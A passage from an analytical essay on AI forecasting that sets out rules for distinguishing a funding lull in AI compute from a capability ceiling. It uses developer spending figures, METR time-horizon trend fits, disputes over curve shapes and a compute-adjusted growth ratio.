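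At Anthropic the shift has gone the other way. Its spending on all compute rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 44% of that in the first period and at most 27% in the second. Free access took up to an estimated $119 million in the first period and $640 million in the second. The rest, which covers training, research and the company's own use of its models, grew about fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion. One reason may be that each chip now serves more people. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have sold them more of its research compute, as a developer short of cash might.

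### The financing strain of autumn 2026

Investors became more nervous in October. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 14% in the month to 23 October, and CoreWeave, the largest listed company that specialises in renting out AI chips, lost more than 38%. According to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 12.3% of its market value in a day after reporting that its cloud revenue had doubled, a record loss of about $500 billion. Investors were reacting to how much the company was spending, so the fall is poor evidence that spending had slowed.

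The hyperscalers also have less cash of their own to spend. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after capex, at $62 billion over twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. They have borrowed to fill the gap. Bond sales by hyperscalers rose from around $17 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026.

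Banks had begun to reach their limits well before the autumn. In May, The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* described how JPMorgan and MUFG had spent months trying to pass on parts of a $38 billion loan package for data centres tied to Oracle. In July, Credit Agricole tried to sell part of a loan in Hong Kong because it had hit its own cap on lending to data centres, as The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure* reported. A bank that reaches such a cap can't lend more to the industry, even if it still thinks the loans are good.

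By November lenders had also tightened credit, mainly for smaller builders. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that three-month sales of US securities backed by data centres were 19.9% lower than a year earlier. The gap between the interest rate on one common type and the rate the US government pays rose from 1.95 percentage points in the first quarter to 2.57. Yet the hyperscalers had sold $296 billion of bonds in the year so far, more than Goldman Sachs had forecast for all of 2026, while sales of the data-centre securities came to only $21.9 billion.

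The Business Times sets out the case that worse is to come. Microsoft and Amazon, the only hyperscalers that disclose AI revenue, together earn $60–70 billion of it a year, against about $400 billion of capex in 2026. A chip may cover its costs for only two to five years, but the interest on the debt is fixed. Lenders have relied on forecasts that spending will keep accelerating, so the industry could run into trouble if spending merely stopped accelerating.

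Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for years that the technology is too limited to justify the money going into it. In August, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that events were bearing this out. OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5, its chief executive Sam Altman had talked of a bubble, and a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing to pay off. Marcus's prediction about finance rests on a claim about capability. If investors withdrew because models had stopped improving, their withdrawal would be a symptom of a ceiling rather than a funding lull. The Business Times' argument requires only that customers adopt AI more slowly than lenders expected, whether or not there is a ceiling.

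The leading developers' revenue has grown rapidly since Marcus's case appeared to be winning. Todd estimates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. In the second quarter its revenue was up 1,368% and its compute costs 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a poor result by the company's standards, but growing 45% every quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

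Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover about 15 months of compute even with no revenue, if its compute bill keeps quadrupling each year. If investors pull back, the effect will probably show first at OpenAI, which looks more exposed. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but its revenue in February was running at a little over $25 billion a year. It has also put off its own listing until 2027.

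### Whether the strain has reached compute

Investment has not slowed so far. The prospectus implies that Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on compute in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Over a longer period, compute spending has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The total computing power of shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, and the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next.

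Microsoft comes closest to being an exception, because it spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast. The company said that outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity late and that its own plans hadn't changed, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Those suppliers include smaller cloud companies, a group that now finds it harder to borrow. If such delays continue, it will be worth finding out whether the suppliers lack parts or money.

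These figures are of little use for predicting 2028, because companies arranged the money for today's chips long ago. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on a $4.5 billion part that has no guarantee and is repaid last. In August Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to limit the leading developers' compute in the near term. That was before the autumn, but commitments like these would keep chips arriving for months after new lending stopped.

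Contract terms show where a cut could come sooner. Anthropic can cancel most of its large contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver. The main exception is its deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At that rate the deal costs almost as much per year as all the compute Anthropic was paying for in the third quarter, so a cancellation would show up in its research compute within months. Oracle already expects a slower decline, with its capex peaking in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and falling in 2029.

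### Other brakes on inputs

Growth in compute can slow even when investors are eager to pay for more. The price of renting a chip is the best way to tell whether the cause is a shortage, which raises the price, or a loss of demand, which lowers it.

| Cause | Spending plans | Price of renting a chip | What else to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding lull | Cut | Falls faster than usual | Lenders withdraw and developers give up contracts |
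| Chip shortage | Hold or rise | Rises | Orders grow faster than deliveries |
| Power shortage | Hold or rise | Rises | Companies hold chips they can't switch on |
| Export controls | Hold outside the restricted country | Rises inside it | Compute slows in one country only |
| Government limits on release | Hold at first | Changes little | Research compute grows but new models stay private |
| Deliberate pacing | Hold or fall | Falls if many developers join | Research gets a smaller share of compute, and developers say why |

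Chips and power have both already run short. In 2025 the supply of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, held back AI chip production, according to Epoch AI. The rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 also points to a shortage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that the company might be left with chips it couldn't plug in for lack of power. Local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of data-centre projects in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. In both cases, a forecaster who looked only at compute might have concluded that investment had slowed while buyers were bidding against each other.

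Bengio and colleagues list export controls among the possible barriers to AI development. The effect of these controls is harder to measure than that of a shortage because buyers evade them. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, so official figures can understate the compute in China.

If AI companies limited the release of their best models, outsiders could easily mistake this for a ceiling, because they would see no better models while research spending kept rising. If companies deliberately slowed development, it would look more like a slowdown in investment. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, so a deliberate slowdown would probably come with a public agreement among companies.

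Compute growth at the leading developers could also slow without any budget cuts if they run out of chips to rent from others. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's, and continuing to quadruple it would require capex to more than double every year. Rental prices would stay high during such a slowdown.

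### A rule for declaring a lull

A forecaster can declare a funding lull when all three of these conditions hold for two quarters in a row:

1. Research compute at the leading developers has less than doubled over the past twelve months.
2. Those developers' spending on compute has grown by less than 35% over the same period.
3. The price of renting a chip is not rising.

On a logarithmic scale, doubling compute is half the recent pace of fourfold growth. The spending threshold is based on the current rate of improvement in chips, at which a developer needs about 34% more money to double its compute (2 ÷ 1.49 = 1.34). The spending condition rules out a developer that has only moved compute from research to customers, and the price condition rules out shortages. Two quarters is long enough to get past most gaps between chip generations. A forecaster still has to check for a pacing agreement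 and whether investors left because the models had stopped improving. Only a comparison of capability with compute can settle why investors left.

The rule is slow to detect a lull. If research compute stopped growing on 1 January 2027, its twelve-month growth would drop below a doubling in the third quarter and the fourth quarter would confirm it, but the data might not arrive until about April 2028. Chip sales can give an earlier warning. If the computing power sold grows by less than 1.6-fold over a year, again for two quarters, a lull may be coming. This threshold should stay fixed rather than depend on the previous year's growth. Growth in chip sales dropped from sixfold to 2.5-fold after 2023, which is almost exactly a halving on a logarithmic scale, so a rule that compared each year with the last would have come close to a false alarm during a boom.

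As of December 2026, investment is far from a lull by this rule. Anthropic's spending on research compute grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, and total compute spending is growing three- to fourfold a year at the two developers with usable figures. If the leading models disappoint in the first half of 2027, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason.

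## Testing for flattening across model generations

A weak run of models in 2027 would therefore point towards a ceiling, provided the weakness is real. To check that, a forecaster has to compare several model generations on one scale. A badly chosen scale can make progress appear to flatten when it hasn't, or hide a real flattening.

### Choosing a scale

Percentage scores have to flatten eventually, because no model can score more than 100%. Suppose the odds that the best model answers a question correctly rise by a factor of about 2.7 every year. The top score goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain peaks at 23 points and then shrinks to 3, although the models improved at the same pace throughout.

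The time horizon and the ECI both undo this squeeze with the same S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

ECI: expected score = σ(slope × (capability of model − difficulty of benchmark))

Time horizon: chance of success = σ(slope × (log of time horizon − log of task length))

On a given test, going from 88% to 95% now counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. Neither scale has an upper limit, so scores on both can keep rising as long as someone supplies harder tests.

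Gregory Lewis, writing as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that this still doesn't give equal units. Units are equal if one step means the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 90. The spacing between models on the ECI depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. Other curves fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

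Benchmark designers also target tasks that current models can almost do. The index could keep climbing in a straight line even as models neared a ceiling, if new tests separated them ever more sharply. Epoch AI's calculation corrects for this only if its assumption about the curves holds. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could explain part of the ECI's acceleration that year. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. It had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

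Lewis points out that on METR's tasks, every extra six percentage points in the share of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. So even though hours are a real unit, the exponential growth may reflect how long tasks take people more than how models improve, if the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, following about a dozen since GPT-2 in 2019.

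The same ambiguity affects slowdowns. If successive models had time horizons of 4, 8, 12 and 16 hours, progress would be steady at 4 hours per model. Measured in doublings, the gains would shrink from 1 to 0.58 to 0.42, and someone could interpret that as an approaching ceiling.

The time horizon also depends on the type of task. One of its main authors at METR warns that it is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The trend can differ too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% time horizon on real work inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR also fits only two numbers per model, so the 50% and 80% time horizons aren't independent, and a bend in both is barely more evidence of flattening than a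 bend in one.

### Which claims about slowing survive

Lewis's argument doesn't affect the ranking of models. If a new model beats its predecessor on a broad set of tasks, it is probably better, whatever the units. So a complete stop in progress can still be detected. If two generations tie on the same tasks, the difference between them is zero on any scale that preserves the ranking, as long as the tasks left room for a better model to score higher.

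Comparisons over the same stretch of a scale also remain valid. If one developer took six months to get from an ECI of 150 to 155 and another took a year, the second was slower over that stretch, even if nobody knows how much capability five points represent. A forecast about a named measure, such as "the time horizon will double by June", can still be judged to have missed, because it was only about that measure.

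A forecaster can say that the doubling time of the time horizon has gone from four months to eight, but not that progress in AI capability in general has halved. Showing that measures built from different tasks slowed at the same time would strengthen the evidence, but the conclusion would still be about those measures. This matters most for a ceiling in the form of rising costs, because that would appear as a gradual bend, which is easy to create or remove by changing the scale of the axis.

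### The dispute over the shape of the curve

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. With h for the time horizon and d for a model's release date, its formula is

log h = β₀ + β₁d, or equivalently h = exp(β₀ + β₁d)

The two β values are estimated from the data. METR found that this exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing. METR adds that the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

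Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve anyway. They used METR's results for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their formula is

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where γ is the ceiling. The curve climbs fastest at its midpoint, and they put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. If they were right, the steepest part of the climb was already over when they published in February 2026.

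The paper compares five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured time horizons. It gives no units for the errors, but squared minutes would make sense, in which case the square root of each error is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit minimised or maximised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple S-curve | Squared error in the time horizon | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
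| Two S-curves multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the log of the time horizon | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The S-curve appears to fit much better, but measuring the error in minutes favours it, because that error depends almost entirely on the newest few models. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2 at four seconds instead of two. The squared error, in minutes, is about 0.001. If the curve misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10%, the squared error is 188, well over 100,000 times as much. On METR's logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error would count about 50 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

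Ge and colleagues fitted their simple curve to that measure, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the other one. Their curve also has three adjustable numbers, while METR's has two, and they tested it on the same models they used to fit it. They concede all of this and call the comparison unfair. They say they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

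The paper doesn't give the fitted ceiling, but we can calculate it because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's values for the models on either side of the midpoint, 6 June 2025, as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes at the midpoint, and so a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

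We can use that ceiling to roughly reconstruct the rest of the curve. If the curve also passes through METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it puts GPT-2 at less than a thousandth of a second, while METR's estimate for GPT-2 is around one second. The curve is too low by a factor of several thousand, but this adds almost nothing to an error measured in minutes because the difference is only about one second.

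Later models exceeded the ceiling. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes seven weeks before the paper's date, although the 95% interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end of that interval is about two and a half times the ceiling.

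METR has published no comparable single figure above that, because its old tasks can't support one. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models remained weaker at work that needs judgement.

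The simple S-curve has therefore failed in the way METR warned such fits would. METR's original exponential also did poorly. Doubling every seven months would have taken the 2 hours 42 minutes of November 2025 to about four hours by the end of March 2026.

### Several S-curves that look like an exponential

Ge and colleagues have a second model that is harder to dismiss. They suppose that a model's capability is the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

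h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the base model and r is reasoning, which counts only for models that use it. When the base model's curve starts to level off, the reasoning curve is at its steepest and keeps the total rising. When fitted to METR's data, the base curve has its midpoint on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning curve has its midpoint on 6 June 2026.

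They also prove a general result about S-curves that follow one another at equal intervals. With three such curves, all three are growing exponentially long before the first midpoint, and their product grows three times as fast as any one of them. After the first midpoint only two still contribute to the growth, after the second only one does, and after the third the product levels off. On a logarithmic chart the line gets less steep at each stage, but an observer with only a few scattered points could easily mistake it for a straight line.

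This simple version can't explain the recent data. Each S-curve's percentage growth rate only falls, so the growth rate of their product only falls too. But the time horizon's growth rate rose around 2024, when its doubling time shortened from about seven months to about four. Growth can speed up in the fitted version because the "1 +" in the formula keeps reasoning from making much difference until r is large enough.

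One way to test the fitted version is to see how well models do without reasoning in writing. If base models had levelled off after November 2024, the newest ones should do little better than older ones under this condition. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this across 43 benchmarks (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). Without CoT, models such as GPT-5.5 reached a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, and that time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The growth is much slower than with reasoning, but it is not a plateau. This is evidence against the fitted base curve, but it doesn't quite refute it because the tasks are different from METR's.

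The other test is how time horizons grow after June 2026. An S-curve at its midpoint has reached half its final height, so from then on reasoning could lengthen time horizons by less than a factor of two. If they instead double every 4.3 months, they would grow 2.6-fold in six months. The two forecasts stay close until about July 2026 and then separate quickly, so the evidence to judge between them has only just begun to arrive. METR's November results favour continued growth.

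Ge and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on either date. If progress comes from a series of breakthroughs, an exponential forecast assumes that the next one will arrive on time, and a curve fitted to past models can't show that it will. If it didn't, we would see a capability ceiling.

### Four curves through the same points

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gets further by modelling the task results directly. Its author estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, then tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially.

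All four fitted the past about equally well, including when the author scored them on predicting results left out of the fit. Their forecasts for the first model with a 50% time horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) were very different:

| Shape | Meaning | Average forecast | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | Exponential growth | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
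| Power law | Faster or slower than exponential | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Saturating | S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | – |

Someone who believed in a ceiling could thus cite the same data as someone who expected acceleration. A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the other shapes would probably fit the earlier models badly. The author refitted all four shapes with the older models included, and they still scored about the same, though none of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around 2024 well. The power law is informative because it could have curved up or down, and the best fit curved up. The data available in early 2026 did not rule out a ceiling, but they showed no sign of one.

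The author and METR's statisticians also disagreed about the level of the time horizons. The reanalysis put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, against METR's 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got figures about twice as high as METR's. These differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to delegate work to a model, but they hardly affect a test for flattening because they shift the estimates for all models up or down together. The straight-line version of the reanalysis gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's figure.

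### How long to wait

If past data can't determine the shape of the trend, the forecaster has to wait for new models, and we can calculate how long. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months and individual models land above or below the trend line with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. If progress stops completely, after six months new models will be 6 / 4.3 = 1.4 doublings below the extrapolated trend line, which is 2.8 standard deviations. If progress slows to half its old rate, the gap will take a year to reach the same size.

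We initially assumed a standard deviation of half a doubling, and measurements up to 2025 support it. METR's 95% error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of half a doubling. METR's exponential fit gives about the same figure. Its R² of 0.98 means that release dates leave only 2% of the variance in the log of the time horizon unexplained. Given the spread of the 15 models' release dates and a doubling time of seven months, that 2% corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling.

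For the newest models the scatter is larger. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings. The waiting time grows in proportion:

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Scatter | Wait after a full stop | Wait after a halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 months | 0.5 doublings | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 0.5 doublings | 10 months | 20 months |
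| 4.3 months | 0.9 doublings | 11 months | 22 months |

With the current tasks, a forecaster would need almost two years to notice that the rate of progress had halved. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because the same odd tasks skew all models' results in the same direction. Better long tasks would help more than any statistical refinement.

A gap of 2.8 standard deviations is a sensible target. If the forecaster raises the alarm whenever a new model lands at least two standard deviations below the line, a true gap of 2.8 triggers it 79% of the time. Without any slowdown, a single model triggers it about 2% of the time, but over ten models the chance of at least one false alarm is around 20%. A single model that lands far below the line is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

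A halved growth rate could also be a false alarm. *METR Time Horizons* predicts one when the one-off boost from reinforcement learning ends. Growth would fall from tenfold a year to the old threefold, which is almost exactly half the rate on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who sees the rate halve should therefore check whether it then settles at the old rate or keeps falling.

### How a chart can flatten when models don't

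METR's measure is most likely to show a false plateau at the top of its range. The suite has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR released the current version in January, it warned that the latest models failed relatively few of them (METR, 2026). Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that once a model solves the hardest tasks, the results no longer put an upper limit on its time horizon. METR can then report only a minimum, and if successive models get the same minimum, the trend looks flat even if they are still improving.

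Near the limit of what the task suite can measure, a better model can get a lower 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks that should have been easy. METR tested what would have happened if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have become steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Its 80% time horizon would have nearly doubled to more than two hours. Looking at raw success rates on long tasks avoids mistaking this kind of improvement in a successor for a decline.

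Changes in analysis have similar effects. In March 2026 METR removed an unintended penalty on steep curves from its calculation, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. Other defensible choices would cut the newest results further. At one doubling every 4.3 months, each cut is equivalent to some months of lost progress:

| Choice | Effect on the newest models' 50% time horizon | Progress that seems to vanish |
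| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap all tasks at 8 hours | −10% to −15% | up to 1 month |
| Remove the penalty (done in March 2026) | up to −20% | up to 1.4 months |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | up to −35% | up to 2.7 months |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | −25% to −40% | 1.8 to 3.2 months |
| Leave out tasks that are public | −40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 months |

None of these choices would have made the simple S-curve right. With task lengths corrected and the public tasks left out, Claude Opus 4.6 still has a time horizon of over five hours. But switching methods halfway through a series could create a bend of several months. Recalculating every model's time horizon with the same method avoids this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) does so for several treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in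 every variant, even though individual time horizons shifted by up to a factor of 2.3. The long trend is robust, but the last one or two points, which matter most for detecting a new bend, are not.

Readers who assume that a chart of test results is complete can mistake a gap in testing for a lack of progress. METR may publish a result long after a model's release, if it tests the model at all. It added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and had added nothing more by August, although Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were all available.

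Developers can also withhold their best models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's study of Anthropic drew on three internal models better than any public one (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single step at Claude Mythos.

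The size of this effect depends on how much the delay changes. If a developer has always released its models two months after finishing them, the public trend is two months late but has the right slope. If the delay then grows from two months to six, the public models fall four months behind the old line, or 0.9 doublings. With a scatter of half a doubling, that is nearly two standard deviations and could set off an alarm. But the gap stops growing once the delay is stable, whereas after a real slowdown it keeps widening.

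### A rule for how many generations must stall

A forecaster should conclude that capability has flattened only if at least two successive generations fall short of the old trend of the best models at two or more of the three leading developers, and no other developer has a model still on that trend. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI top the ECI, so these two belong among the three, and Google is the natural third.

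The two generations in this test should be about six months apart. Developers often release flagships more often than that, but the waiting times above show that after a shorter interval a stalled model is still too close to the trend to tell apart from it. The forecaster draws a separate trend line for each developer in advance, because a developer already behind the leader would otherwise count as stalled from the start. A developer has stalled if its best model is at least one doubling below its own line after twelve months and the gap is larger than it was after six. The second condition excludes most cases in which the developer is merely releasing its models later than before.

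If progress had halved at all three developers and their errors were independent, this test would detect the slowdown at two or more of them about four times in five. If nothing had changed, it would give a false alarm between 0.2% and 2% of the time, depending on how correlated the developers' errors are. These figures assume a scatter of 0.5 doublings. With METR's older tasks and a scatter of 0.9 doublings, the threshold has to rise to 1.8 doublings and the second check has to wait until 22 months have passed.

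The test requires that no developer is still on the old trend, because a ceiling would affect everyone using broadly the same methods. One developer can stall because it made a bad bet or lost its best researchers, and two can stall because they copied each other. But if a third stays on that trend with broadly the same methods, those methods have not reached their limit.

The time horizon's units may not be equal, so a second measure should also show flattening. The top ECI score should rise by less than seven points over the same year, half its recent pace. The forecaster should ignore any test on which the best models already score above about 90%, and recalculate all results using the same tasks and method. If a developer says it is holding back a stronger model, a stall in its released models shouldn't count as flattening until someone outside the company has tested the stronger one.

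## Adjusting progress for the compute that went in

If the leading developers all fall behind their trend lines in the same year, progress has slowed, but perhaps only because they were all short of compute. The growth ratio distinguishes a compute shortage from a ceiling on capability. It is the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of research compute, both on a logarithmic scale. The ratio stays steady if only investment has slowed, but falls if capability has reached a ceiling.

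### Deriving the ratio

Write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, A for the algorithmic factor and g for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues start from is then

g(Y) = yield × [g(C) + g(A)]

where the yield is, as before, the percentage gain in Y from a 1% rise in A × C.

They then need an account of where better algorithms come from. They take an equation that economists use for new ideas in general, with the compute spent on experiments, E, as the only input:

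dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ is larger the more that extra experiments help. The exponent β is larger the faster improvements become hard to find. Dividing both sides by A turns the left-hand side into the growth rate of A:

g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β

As long as experiments grow exponentially, this rate settles down. If algorithms improve too fast, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress picks up. The rate is steady when top and bottom grow equally fast, so that λ × g(E) = β × g(A), or

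g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

A developer whose compute for experiments never grew would therefore find improvements more and more slowly.

Finally, suppose developers always split their research compute, R, between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and

growth ratio = g(Y) / g(R) = yield × (1 + λ/β)

Spending doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If the yield is the same at every scale, a developer that halves its compute growth also halves the growth of its time horizon, and the ratio doesn't change. A ceiling would lower the ratio, whether it came from larger training runs adding less capability than they used to (a lower yield) or from experiments producing fewer better methods (a lower λ/β).

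### A worked example

A time horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 12 / 7 = 1.71 times a year. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice, so the growth ratio is 1.71 / 2 = 0.86.

| Situation | Doublings of research compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend | 2 | 7 months | 0.86 |
| Funding lull | 1 | 14 months | 0.86 |
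| Ceiling | 2 | 14 months | 0.43 |
| Both | 1 | 28 months | 0.43 |

We can check the figure of 0.86 against estimates of the ratio's parts. Whitfill and colleagues put the yield at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which together give 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89. All of these numbers are rough, so the agreement is partly luck. Whitfill and colleagues also found that, for OpenAI alone, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, which would put the ratio close to 1.

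If research compute actually grew threefold a year, the ratio was 1.08, and if it grew fivefold, the ratio was 0.74. Neither error in the compute estimate is large enough to look like a halving of the ratio, as long as the forecaster estimates compute the same way before and after the slowdown.

Equal steps on the ECI are meant to be equal gains, so we can divide points directly by doublings of compute. At 14 points and two doublings a year, the recent pace is 7 points per doubling.

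### Changes in the ratio that don't come from a ceiling

The ratio has recently been well above its long-run figure of 0.86. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months and compute still quadruples each year, the ratio is 1.4. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to threefold growth a year, which would bring the ratio down to 0.79. Anyone who had taken 1.4 as normal might mistake this fall of over 40% for a ceiling. The long-run figure is a safer baseline because it would show that the ratio had only returned to about its old level.

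Sudden changes in spending also move the ratio temporarily, because algorithmic progress takes time to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues say that half the adjustment takes months. By their equation, it takes six months if compute quadruples each year and λ is 1, and a year if compute only doubles. If compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithms at first keep improving at the old pace. During that time, the time horizon grows by about 1.3 doublings a year, and the ratio jumps from 0.89 to 1.3 before it drifts back. If compute growth instead jumps from fourfold to eightfold, the ratio drops to 0.74 until the extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress.

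The assumption of constant proportions is weaker than the paper suggests. Whitfill and colleagues show that the error disappears if training and experiments grow at the same rate, or if experiments take about 0.95 times as much compute as training. They consider both conditions plausible. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so the second condition is far from met and the error disappears only if the first holds. A developer that prefers to run experiments might quadruple its research compute in a year while only doubling its largest training run. If training started at a tenth of the budget, the expected growth of the time horizon would fall by 24%, and so would the ratio, even though nothing was wrong with the methods. OpenAI made such a shift around GPT-5. The effect is too small to explain a halving, but a forecaster should check for it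 before worrying about a ratio of 0.65.

### What two model families show

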